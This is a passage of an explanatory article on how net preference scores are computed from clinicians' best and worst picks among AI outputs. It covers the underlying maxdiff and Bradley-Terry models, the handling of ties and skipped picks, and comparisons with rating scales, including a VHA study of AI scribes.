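# Net preference scores from clinicians' best and worst picks among AI outputs

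## What are clinicians asked to do, and what does the score report?

Clinicians read several AI answers to the same case, then pick the best and the worst. A net preference score summarises how they judge one AI system's answers against those of its rivals, on a scale from -100 to +100.

Suppose a neurologist is asked to pick the best and worst of four AI answers to a question about an otherwise healthy 50-year-old who has just had a first seizure. The laboratory results are normal, and the doctor asking the question wants to know what to do next. Clinicians do put such questions to chatbots. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost identical one from the study's website, where clinicians question two unnamed language models and choose between the replies. The neurologist's four answers are labelled only A to D. Answer A recommends an MRI scan of the brain and an EEG (a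 recording of the brain's electrical activity) and briefly explains what each might reveal. Answer B recommends the same two tests, but halfway down a long page on the causes of seizures. Answer C suggests a CT scan and a referral but leaves out the EEG. Answer D advises starting an anti-seizure drug and seeing the patient again in three months, with no scan. The neurologist marks A as best and D as worst, leaves B and C unmarked, and goes on to the next case.

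Each of those four texts is an *output*, which is whatever an AI system produces for one case: an answer, a note, a summary or a reply in a conversation. The *system* is the product or model that produced it, and the *vendor* is the company that supplies the system. The outputs one clinician sees side by side for one case form a *comparison set*, and her two marks together are a *best-worst pick*.

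The letters provide *blinding*, which means the neurologist cannot see which system wrote which answer, so a vendor's reputation should not sway her. A careful organiser also shuffles the order, so that answer A does not always come from the same product. Even without names, a system's sources and citation style can reveal which system it is. For this reason, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which assigned some evaluators to plain text and others to text with citations, made the plain text its main analysis.

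Suppose a system's outputs appear in 200 comparison sets across many cases and clinicians. If clinicians pick them as best 80 times (40%) and as worst 30 times (15%), the net preference score is 40 minus 15, or +25. The other 90 appearances, where clinicians picked the output as neither, count as zero. A score of +100 would mean that clinicians picked the system as best every time. A score of zero is harder to interpret. It could mean that clinicians never picked the system as best or worst, or that they picked it as best in half the cases and as worst in the other half.

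The score also depends on the other answers in the set. Louviere, Flynn and Marley (2015), in *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of their textbook on this kind of task, caution that the best option in a set may be unacceptable and the worst may be acceptable. The neurologist would have had to pick a best answer about the seizure patient even if all four had left out the scan, and a worst even if all four had been excellent.

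The net preference score differs from the Net Promoter Score, which has a similar name and also subtracts one share from another. For a Net Promoter Score, a company asks customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend its product, then subtracts the percentage who answer 6 or below from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Each customer rates a single product, so every product on the market could score +60. Net preference scores cannot all be high, because every comparison set has exactly one best and one worst pick. Among systems that appear equally often, the scores average zero.

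### Why people call it a pairwise method

The neurologist looked at four answers at once, yet people describe the method as pairwise. They do so because one can unpack her two marks into a list of verdicts on pairs. Four outputs make six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then five of the six follow:

- A over B
- A over C
- A over D
- B over D
- C over D

Only the order of B and C remains unknown. Sawtooth Software's *What Is MaxDiff?*, a page in the survey software company's manual, gives the same list for four items and notes that with five items, the best and worst picks determine the order within seven of the ten pairs.

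Picking the best and worst of *k* outputs settles 2*k* − 3 of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The best output ranks above the other *k* − 1, and the worst ranks below the other *k* − 1. Both counts include the pair of best and worst, so the total is 2(*k* − 1) − 1 = 2*k* − 3.

| Outputs in the set | Pairs in total | Pairs settled by one pick | Pairs left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
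| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 28 |

Picking the best and worst of three outputs ranks all three. With ten outputs, the picks leave the order of most pairs unknown, and the clinician has much more to read. Four is a common compromise. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), which used the method to rank passages from an old survey, chose four because the picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs.

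The task is efficient because it asks for the worst answer as well as the best. If the neurologist had picked only the best, she would have settled three pairs instead of five, and D would not have been ranked against B or C. In *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013) asked 420 Sydney residents to choose among six weekend destinations, three at a time, and worked through one respondent's choices in detail. The "best" picks alone did not distinguish between that respondent's two least popular destinations, but adding the "worst" picks put them in order.

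When there are more candidates than a person can sensibly compare at once, organisers split them into smaller, overlapping sets. In the same survey, Louviere and colleagues spread the six destinations over ten sets of three, so that each destination appeared five times in total and twice with each of the others. An evaluator can rotate a dozen AI systems through sets of four in much the same way. Showing someone every pair instead soon becomes impractical, since 12 systems make 66 pairs and the 72 items that Louviere and colleagues give as a larger example would make 2,556.

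The score relies on Louviere, Flynn and Marley's assumption that "best" and "worst" are the two ends of one scale, like the tallest and the shortest person in a group. But clinical quality may not be one scale. If the neurologist chose A because it was clear and rejected D because it was dangerous, then "A over B" is a judgment about clarity and "B over D" is a judgment about safety, yet the score counts both as the same kind of win.

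### Where the method comes from

Researchers call the general technique best-worst scaling. Jordan Louviere devised it in 1987 at the University of Alberta because he was curious what he could do with people's bottom choices as well as their top ones. Louviere, Flynn and Marley write that he made up a small example and gave it to a PhD student, Tulin Erdem, who completed it and asked how it worked. He told her he had no idea, but that the extra information might be useful.

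Adam Finn and Louviere published the first application in 1992, in the *Journal of Public Policy and Marketing*. They measured how much the public worried about food safety and found little worry in their sample. According to the textbook, this finding helped avert an expensive advertising campaign to reassure the public. Marketing reviewers then rejected every paper on the method that Louviere and his collaborators submitted during the rest of the 1990s. In 2005, Tony Marley and Louviere developed the formal theory, working out the statistical properties of best-minus-worst counts.

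Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2007), in *Best-Worst Scaling*, wrote the guide that many health economists followed, using a pilot study on quality of life. They argued that a best-worst task can support or refute a statement such as "quality of care matters more than waiting time", which conventional choice experiments cannot do. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, searched two databases and found 53 applications in health up to September 2015. The method has since spread well beyond medicine, and *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa* (2024) reports a database of 623 published studies from all fields.

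In *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* (2023), physical therapists saw four treatment recommendations at a time and picked the one they were most willing to follow and the one they were least willing to follow. Each therapist worked through seven sets drawn from 60 recommendations. The neurologist's task is very similar, but the therapists judged a fixed list of sentences, while an AI system writes something new for every case. This affects how to read a score, because clinicians pick individual outputs but the score is given to the system, averaged over whichever cases the organiser chose.

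The subtraction is standard in this literature. Language researchers use best-worst scaling to grade words and phrases by emotional tone, and they calculate scores in the same way. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) defines an item's score as the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. The result is on a scale from -1 to 1, and multiplying it by 100 gives the net preference score.

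Market researchers mostly know the technique by its commercial name, MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference scaling". Sawtooth Software uses the two names interchangeably. Louviere, Flynn and Marley dislike this, partly because the inventor did not choose the name and partly because it describes only one way a person might choose. In that method, a person compares all 12 possible best-and-worst combinations of four options and picks the one with the widest gap between best and worst. A person might instead pick the best option first and then the worst of the remaining three. Louviere, Flynn and Marley add that the distinction hardly matters for conclusions about large groups of people.

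### Why evaluators of medical AI turned to preference

Researchers have usually tested language models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice exams. Benchmarks such as MedQA take their questions from licensing and board exams, and a computer can mark the replies against an answer key. But when Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions that clinicians had brought to their site, only about a third resembled the factual recall of those exams. The proportions are approximate because a model did the sorting. About another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth were short cases like the seizure patient. Others were requests for a piece of writing. One user wanted a simple way to explain to patients how tension headaches, migraines and cluster headaches differ. Another wanted a template for an infertility workup, which can't be marked against an answer key.

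Even where the facts are settled, free text is difficult to mark. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that two correct replies can differ in wording, order, terminology and level of detail, and that a single reply can mix correct statements with false ones. A program that looks for matching phrases will therefore often mark replies wrongly. Some questions also have no single right answer because they leave something out. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, note that local resources, guidelines and the patient's wishes all shape real clinical questions. The question about the seizure patient, for example, does not specify whether the hospital has an MRI scanner.

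Asking for a preference removes the need for an answer key, because a clinician can choose between two replies without anyone first writing an ideal one. But clinicians decide what to base their choice on, and they may not choose mainly on medical accuracy. MedArena users gave reasons for 153 of 1,571 preferences. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is a reason to be careful about equating "preferred" with "correct".

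Most published clinical comparisons show two outputs instead of four. With two, naming the better one also names the worse one, and the net preference score becomes the *win difference*, which is wins minus losses, divided by all of a system's comparisons. The task still varies between evaluations. On MOOVE, the platform that supplied the data for Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians select the better of two responses and also score responses individually on a list of criteria. MedArena also offers "tie" and "neither", and lets the clinician continue the conversation for several turns before choosing, so the choice covers the whole exchange. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* asked evaluators five separate questions about each pair: which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. They answered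 each on a five-step scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". A system could therefore have five different win differences, and be ahead on completeness but behind on accuracy.

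## How is a net preference score calculated?

Written as a formula, the calculation for one system is:

net preference score = 100 × (best picks − worst picks) ÷ appearances

Suppose four systems each answer the same 100 clinical questions, and a clinician picks the best and worst of the four answers to each question.

| System | Best | Worst | Neither | Net preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
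| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | +30 |
| B | 30 | 35 | 35 | -5 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 35 | 55 | -25 |

The best and worst columns each add up to 100, so the four scores add up to zero. This is true whenever every system appears in every set and clinicians always make both picks. Readers can use this to check a published table. If every system appeared in every set but the scores don't add up to zero, allowing for rounding, the table has left out a system or some clinicians skipped a pick.

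B and C have middling scores only five points apart, but clinicians singled out B's answer in 65 of the 100 cases, split almost evenly between best and worst, and C's in only 40. A hospital thinking of buying B would want to examine the 35 cases where it came last. B may be excellent on some kinds of question and poor on others, or clinicians may disagree about its style. A zero can be ambiguous even when there are few picks. Orme (2009), in *MaxDiff Analysis*, tabulates every score that an item can get from one person who sees it four times, and three different records give zero: no picks, one best and one worst, and two of each. A vendor should therefore publish both shares, because readers can't recover B's 30% and 35% from a score of -5.

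### How the score relates to winning pairs

When each set has two outputs, the net preference score is wins minus losses, so a system that wins 60 comparisons and loses 40 scores +20.

With three outputs, a system's score equals its wins minus losses against each of the other two, averaged across both comparisons. The best output beats both others and averages +1, the middle one beats one and loses to the other for an average of 0, and the worst loses to both and averages -1. Best and worst picks assign these same values.

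With four outputs, the two measures differ. If a clinician ranked all four, the second-place output would beat two of the others and lose to one, averaging +1/3. The third-place output would average -1/3. A best-worst pick gives both a zero.

| Place in a full ranking of four | Value in the net preference score | Average win difference |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1/3 |
| Third | 0 | -1/3 |
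| Fourth | -1 | -1 |

The score effectively treats the pair that the clinician left unranked as a tie. This usually does little harm, but it can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose system A comes second in all 100 cases, while system B comes first in 20 and third in 80. A scores 0 and B scores +20, even though A's answer was better than B's in 80 of the 100 cases. On average win difference, A scores +33 and B about -7. Larger sets leave more pairs unranked, so there are more opportunities for such reversals.

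### An example with physicians' rankings

With three answers, picking the best and worst gives the same information as ranking all three, so real ranking data can be used to check the arithmetic. Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked physicians to rank three answers to questions that patients had posted on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. One answer came from GPT-4.0, one from Meta AI and one from a verified physician on the forum. The survey hid the sources and shuffled the order. Fifty-two physicians completed it between March and May 2025, each ranking the answers to three questions, and the published averages are based on 150 rankings.

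Blankson reports mean ranks, where 1 is most preferred and 3 is least preferred. Subtracting a mean rank from 2 converts it to a net preference score. A rank of 1 becomes +1, a rank of 2 becomes 0 and a rank of 3 becomes -1, so the average is the share of best picks minus the share of worst picks.

One can also recover the shares of first and last places from the means and standard deviations that Blankson gives. The square of a converted rank is 1 if the answer came first or last and 0 if it came in the middle, so the average of the squares is the share of rankings that put the answer first or last. That average equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean, which for GPT-4.0 is 0.68² + 0.37², or about 0.60. Since first places outnumber last places by 37 percentage points, about 48% of rankings put GPT-4.0 first and about 11% put it last.

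| Source of the answer | Mean rank | Net preference score | Best (approx.) | Worst (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 1.63 | +37 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 1.83 | +17 | 36% | 19% |
| Physician | 2.53 | -53 | 16% | 69% |

The pairwise results can be used to check the score. GPT-4.0's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons and above Meta AI's in 86 of 150. Wins minus losses come to +57 and +15 percentage points, which average +36. The mean rank gave +37, a difference of one or two verdicts out of 300.

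The mean ranks also show how Meta AI did against the physicians. An answer's rank is one more than the number of answers placed above it, so the physicians' mean rank of 2.53 implies that their answers lost about 230 of their 300 pairings. They lost 118 of those to GPT-4.0, so they lost about 112 of their 150 pairings with Meta AI.

None of this should guide a purchase today. Both models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The physicians they were compared with were volunteers writing on a public forum, and most doctors would answer a patient in clinic differently.

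### The maxdiff model

A score records what clinicians picked. A statistical model goes a step further and estimates how strong each system would have to be for those picks to be likely. Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed the theory for best-worst picks, and Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, restate its central model, maxdiff, in a compact form. Each system has a strength *u*. The probability that a clinician picks system *i* as best and system *j* as worst is proportional to the exponential of the gap between them:

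P(best *i*, worst *j*) ∝ exp(*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*))

The probability of each combination of best and worst is this quantity divided by its total across all possible combinations (there are 12 in a set of four). If all four systems were equally strong, each combination would have a probability of 1 in 12. The further A is ahead of D, the more often "A best, D worst" should turn up and the less often "D best, A worst" should.

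What makes the model convenient is that it needs only the best-minus-worst counts. To find the probability of all 100 picks in the four-system example, one multiplies 100 such terms together, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. Each time a clinician picks A as best, *u*(A) goes into the sum, and each time a clinician picks A as worst, *u*(A) comes out again. After 100 cases the exponent is

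30*u*(A) − 5*u*(B) + 0*u*(C) − 25*u*(D)

and the coefficients are the net counts. The total that each term is divided by depends on which systems were in the set, not on which ones the clinician picked, so it's the same in all 100 cases. Any two sets of results with the same net counts therefore lead to the same estimated strengths. Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*, and Louviere and colleagues credit Marley and Louviere with showing that best-minus-worst counts have it. Their practical conclusion is that a researcher can often skip the model and use the counts.

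Fitting the model means choosing the strengths that make the observed picks most probable. At those strengths, each system's expected score under the model equals its actual score. Only the differences between strengths matter, so one system's strength can be set to zero. With C set to zero in the example, A has a strength of 0.47, B -0.08 and D -0.39. With these strengths, "A best, D worst" should occur in about 17% of cases and "D best, A worst" in about 3%.

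But the data can contain more information than the model needs. Here are the picks from the example beside those expected under the fitted model.

| System | Actual best / worst | Expected best / worst | Score (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 10 | 42 / 12 | +30 |
| B | 30 / 35 | 21 / 26 | -5 |
| C | 20 / 20 | 23.5 / 23.5 | 0 |
| D | 10 / 35 | 13 / 38 | -25 |

The model necessarily reproduces every score, and it is close on both shares for A, C and D. For B, it predicts that clinicians would pick the answer as best or worst 47 times, but they did so 65 times. Maxdiff gives each system one fixed strength, and a system with B's strength should be picked as neither about half the time. The net count discards B's tendency to be picked as either best or worst, and the model can't represent it. The sufficiency result is therefore a good reason to trust the counts where the model roughly holds,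 but it doesn't justify withholding the two shares.

### From maxdiff to Bradley-Terry

In a set of two there are only two possible combinations, "A best, B worst" and "B best, A worst". The maxdiff formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

which is the Bradley-Terry model with every strength doubled. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings that chess players use today are a close relative. Its usual form gives each competitor a positive rating π:

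P(A beats B) = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

If A has a rating of 3 and B a rating of 1, A should beat B three times out of four. Strength is the logarithm of the rating, and A's strength minus B's is the log of the odds that A beats B.

For pairs, the sufficient statistic is each system's number of wins, given which systems were compared. Hamilton and colleagues explain how Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber derived the Bradley-Terry model from this property in 1963. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If all three results were reversed, every system would still have one win, so if win totals contain all the information about strength, the two patterns must be equally likely. For that to be true whatever the strengths, odds must multiply along a chain, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model: the odds of A beating B, times the odds of B beating C, must equal the odds of A beating C.

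The physicians' rankings come close to fitting this rule. GPT-4.0 beat Meta AI at odds of about 1.3 to 1, and Meta AI beat the physicians at about 2.9 to 1. Multiplying these odds predicts that GPT-4.0 would beat the physicians at about 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. It did so 79% of the time. This isn't a demanding test, because there are only three competitors and each ranking supplies all three comparisons, so they aren't independent. Still, one strength per source describes these results well, unlike those for system B in the invented example.

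A computer can fit the model by repeating one step. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals from pairwise verdicts, starts by giving every proposal the same rating. It then replaces each rating with the proposal's number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of times the two proposals met, divided by their combined ratings. A proposal's rating rises if it won more often than the current ratings predict and falls if it won less often. The process stops when no rating changes by more than one part in 100 million. At that point, expected wins match actual wins for every proposal, which is the same condition that maxdiff imposes on best-minus-worst counts.

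Comparing published strengths requires knowing which model produced them. De Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, point out that most software packages fit the step-by-step version, with the best pick first and the worst pick second. In that version, the options for the worst pick depend on which output was picked as best, so the fit needs separate best and worst counts rather than just net counts. With only two outputs, the best pick determines the worst, so this version gives Bradley-Terry without the doubling. The same gap of 0.5 between two systems would mean that the stronger wins 73% of pairs under maxdiff and 62% under the step-by-step version.

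### How much do simple counts lose?

When the design is balanced, simple counts perform almost as well as more elaborate methods. Orme, who works for Sawtooth Software, tested this on a client's data in which 287 people had each judged 15 items in 15 sets of five. He calculated each person's scores from 12 of the sets and used them to predict the best and worst picks in the other three. Simple counts predicted 63.0% of those picks correctly, compared with 63.3% for a logit model fitted to each person separately (the same family of model as maxdiff). Hierarchical Bayes, which fills gaps in one person's answers with information from everyone else's, reached 64.2%. Guessing would have got 20%. Orme warns that hit rates are a blunt way to compare models, but the average scores across the whole sample also matched closely, with a somewhat wider spread under hierarchical Bayes. Sawtooth sells software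 for hierarchical Bayes, so it had no commercial reason to favor simple counts.

Louviere and colleagues found much the same in their survey of weekend destinations. When they plotted the estimates from three regression models against best-minus-worst counts, each set fell close to a straight line. The counts also tracked the number of trips people reported taking to each place in the past year, with an R² of 0.86.

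Lipovetsky and Conklin (2014), in *Best-Worst Scaling in analytical closed-form solution*, derived a formula that gives the strengths directly, without the repeated steps of full model-fitting. Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016), in *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, compared it with best-worst scores and concluded that both have a rationale. Strengths are more useful for predicting how often one system will beat another, because the model converts them into probabilities. Subtracting worst picks from best picks is enough to rank four systems on a balanced set of cases.

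Counts also have an advantage at the extremes. If clinicians prefer a system's output in every comparison, its net preference score is +100. A Bradley-Terry model has no finite estimate of that system's strength, because a higher value always fits the results better. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) notes that this happens often when there are many items and few judgments, and that estimates from sparse data can be badly biased even when they are finite. Analysts usually add a penalty that pulls extreme strengths back towards the rest, but the paper describes published work as "frustratingly unclear" about which penalty, if any, the researchers used. If a vendor reports a model-based strength for a system that won every comparison, the figure may depend as much on the penalty as on the system.

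### Ties, skipped picks and unequal appearances

The basic formula assumes that every clinician makes both picks in every set. Blankson ensured this by requiring an answer to every question and analysing only completed surveys. This keeps the calculation simple, but a physician who sees no difference between two answers has to report a preference anyway.

If a pairwise comparison allows ties, the win difference counts them only in the denominator. A system with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win difference of 20 out of 100, or +20. Treating each tie as half a win for both sides, as *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* does in its Bradley-Terry fit, gives the system 60% of the wins and its rivals 40%, so the difference is still +20. Dropping the ties gives 20 out of 80, or +25. Dropping ties exaggerates the difference more when there are more of them, so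 a report should always give their number.

A model can also treat a tie as a separate outcome. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) cites an extension of Bradley-Terry that Roger Davidson published in 1970. The extension adds one parameter for how readily judges declare a tie, and makes ties most likely between systems of equal strength. It doesn't cover the "neither" button on MedArena. The win difference counts "tie" and "neither" as zero, even though a clinician may click "tie" when both replies are excellent and clicks "neither" to reject both.

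If a clinician can't choose between two equally good answers in a set of four, an organiser who allows ties can give each half a best pick, which keeps the scores adding up to zero. Skipped picks can upset this balance. Suppose clinicians name a best answer in all 100 cases but skip the worst in 20. With 100 best picks and only 80 worst picks, the four systems' scores add up to +20, which makes them look better overall than they should. Leaving out the 20 incomplete cases brings the total back to zero, but if clinicians skipped the worst pick because all four answers were good, the remaining cases are the ones where some system did badly.

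When clinicians skip a set, the organiser has to decide whether it counts as an appearance. Counting 20 skipped sets in addition to those in the example would cut A's score from +30 to +25 and bring every other score closer to zero by the same proportion. Neither choice is wrong, but evaluations that treat skipped sets differently will produce different scores from identical picks.

Some systems may also appear more often than others, for instance because a vendor joined late. Dividing by appearances fixes the most obvious problem this causes. A latecomer with 16 best picks and 4 worst picks in 40 sets scores +30, the same as A scores over 100 sets. The scores then no longer necessarily add up to zero, but their average weighted by appearances is still zero. Louviere and colleagues dealt with unequal appearances when 529 academics judged more than 70 marketing journals, because random assignment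 showed some journals more often than others. They multiplied each journal's counts by the average number of appearances and divided by that journal's number, which is equivalent to using shares.

Shares don't correct for which rivals a system was compared with. If the latecomer mostly met weak rivals, its +30 was easier to get than A's. Orme explains that counting ignores the strength of the competition in each set, while a logit model takes it into account. It is better to prevent the problem with a *balanced incomplete block design*, a schedule in which every system appears equally often and meets every other system equally often. If the schedule ends up unbalanced, a fitted model can adjust for the strength of the rivals, provided the sets overlap. If clinicians only compared systems A to D with one another, and E to H with one another, no model could determine whether A is better than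 E.

Pooling all the picks gives a clinician who judged 200 cases ten times the weight of one who judged 20, so one prolific reviewer who likes long answers can move the result. Calculating a score for each clinician and then averaging the scores gives every clinician equal weight, but scores from those who judged only a few cases are noisier.

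## What does picking best and worst gain or lose against other ways of judging?

Instead of picking the best and worst outputs, clinicians can compare two at a time, rank a whole set, rate each output on a scale, or mark each one against a *rubric*, a list of stated criteria. These methods differ in how much a clinician has to read, how much each judgement reveals, whether a strict judge can distort the result, and whether the result indicates that an output is good enough to use.

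| Method | Outputs read per judgement | Pairs settled | Can a strict judge distort it? | Absolute quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | No | No |
| Best-worst pick from four | 4 | 5 | No | No |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 6 | No | No |
| Rating scale | 1 | None directly | Yes | Yes, if judges share a standard |
| Rubric | 1 | None directly | Somewhat | Yes, on the listed criteria |

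### Reading time and information

Best-worst picks yield more comparisons from the same reading. A clinician who picks the best and worst of four answers settles five pairwise comparisons, but would settle only two by judging the answers as two separate pairs. The five comparisons come from only two decisions, so they give less information than five made separately. If the clinician misreads one answer and wrongly marks it as best, up to three of the five comparisons will be wrong.

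Physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five questions. Comparing four answers would take about four minutes if the time doubled. It might take longer, because the clinician has to keep four long texts in mind. But she reads the case only once, which saves a lot of time for visit notes, because a careful judge first listens to the recording or reads the transcript.

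Once a clinician has picked the best and worst of four outputs, a full ranking needs only one more decision, the order of the middle two. A full ranking also prevents the reversals that can occur when second and third place both count as zero. However, the middle of a ranking may be its least stable part. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models rank eight answers to the same medical questions, with and without a list of criteria, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. The two conditions produced the same first place 87% of the time but the same full order only 16% of the time. Matching all eight places is a demanding test, and language models aren't clinicians. Still, most of the changes were among answers of similar quality. With sets of four, the extra decision probably takes little enough effort to be worth asking for.

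### Strict and lenient judges

Suppose one neurologist rates the four seizure answers 5, 4, 4 and 3 out of 5, and a stricter colleague rates them 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their average ratings are 4 and 2, yet they would pick the same best and worst answers. If the lenient neurologist rated mostly one vendor's answers, that vendor would look better than it deserved.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated notes from 97 outpatient visits. Each visit had one note by an AI scribe (software that turns a recorded visit into a clinical note) and one by a physician working from the same recording. One of the two cardiology raters gave consistently lower scores than the other evaluators. Because each rater scored both notes, this strictness cancelled out in the comparison between AI and physician, but it made cardiology hard to compare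 with the other specialties.

A rating study can therefore avoid most of the problem by having every clinician rate every system on the same cases. Best-worst picks give the same protection automatically, which matters most when each clinician judges a different handful of cases.

### Direct tests against rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods by asking crowd workers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 workers rated each term from -4 to 4. In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight different sets, and ten workers judged each set, so both versions used about 64,000 annotations.

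Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each method's annotations randomly into two halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and measured how well the two rankings matched. Over 100 splits, the average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst picks and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer annotations. About 9,600 best-worst picks in each half were as reliable as about 32,000 ratings.

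Best-worst picking used 70% fewer annotations than rating, but each pick involves reading four terms. The 9,600 picks therefore required about 38,500 readings, 20% more than the ratings did. Picking still saves work when the items are single words, which take almost no time to read, but that saving could disappear with page-long clinical notes, where reading is most of the work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to measure the mental effort of each task.

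One of their results suggests that best-worst picks might help with clinical text. The advantage was largest for the phrases that people found hardest to rate. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst picks and only 0.17 with ratings. Clinical notes are even harder to rate, but a result from two-word phrases may well not carry over to them. High reliability also means only that different people produce similar scores. If every clinician favoured longer answers, the scores would be very reliable but could still be wrong.

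In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge whether AI-written news summaries were faithful to the original articles. Best-worst scaling was more reliable than ratings across two datasets, and the reliability of ratings depended heavily on the dataset and the task design. This is better evidence for clinical use because the workers judged whole texts on a factual question, but news summaries are shorter than most clinical notes, and the workers weren't specialists.

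Palm and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences on full clinical notes, though they compared notes in pairs rather than larger sets. Physicians' notes had a slightly higher average rating, 4.25 out of 5 against 4.20, but evaluators preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39% of the time, a win difference of +8 for the AI. They preferred the AI notes more often despite finding hallucinations in more of them than in the physicians' notes.

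The way the average combines ten criteria may explain this. AI notes scored 0.43 points higher for thoroughness and 0.67 points lower for succinctness. Without succinctness, the AI notes would have been slightly ahead on average. An unweighted average gives succinctness the same weight as accuracy, whereas a clinician choosing between two notes applies her own weights. Neither result settles which notes were better. The study also came from Suki, which makes the scribe, and a single physician in each specialty wrote all the human notes.

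### What ratings add: the Veterans Health Administration study

Ratings can show that every system in a comparison is poor. One example is a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. In it, 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and another had masked speakers.

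Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). HealthDay (2026) says it has ten domains, including accuracy, organization and usefulness, each scored on a five-point scale, for a maximum of 50. Human notes scored higher in all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives figures for three of those visits.

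| Visit | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure care management | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

Best-worst picks among the 11 scribes would have missed nearly all of this, because the scribes' scores would have averaged zero for every visit. Including a human note in every set would have shown that people wrote better notes, but not how much better. If raters always picked the human note as best, it would score +100 whether the gap was 6 points or 23.

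Scoring each domain separately also showed where the AI notes were weakest. Across all the visits, they trailed human notes by 1.23 points out of 5 for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness. A vendor can work on those problems more easily than on a low preference score.

But a hospital can't use the VHA study to choose a scribe. According to Federal Practitioner, the researchers wrote that "given contractual limitations, we cannot interpret the results for specific vendors". Without such limits, ratings can compare vendors too. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which 18 emergency physicians used two scribes, and notes from DAX averaged 39 on a modified PDQI-9 against 36.5 for Abridge. The VHA study also tested unedited drafts, while clinicians are supposed to correct a scribe's note before it enters the patient's record. Editing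 might remove some of the gap, but it would take clinicians' time.

Readers also need a reference point to call a rating good or bad. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* gives approximate PDQI-9 scores of 36.6 for a "good" note and 26.2 for a "bad" one. Those values don't apply directly to the VHA's scale, because researchers often add or remove domains. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared 18 pairs of notes on a scale with a maximum of 40. AI notes averaged 37.06 and clinicians' notes 34.6. A score of 37 is nearly perfect on that scale but would be well below the VHA's maximum.

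Ratings also depend on how difficult the cases are. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports an average of 36.2, lower than scribes had scored in real clinics, but its simulated visits were deliberately challenging. Readers can therefore compare ratings from different studies, though only loosely.

### The case for and against rubrics

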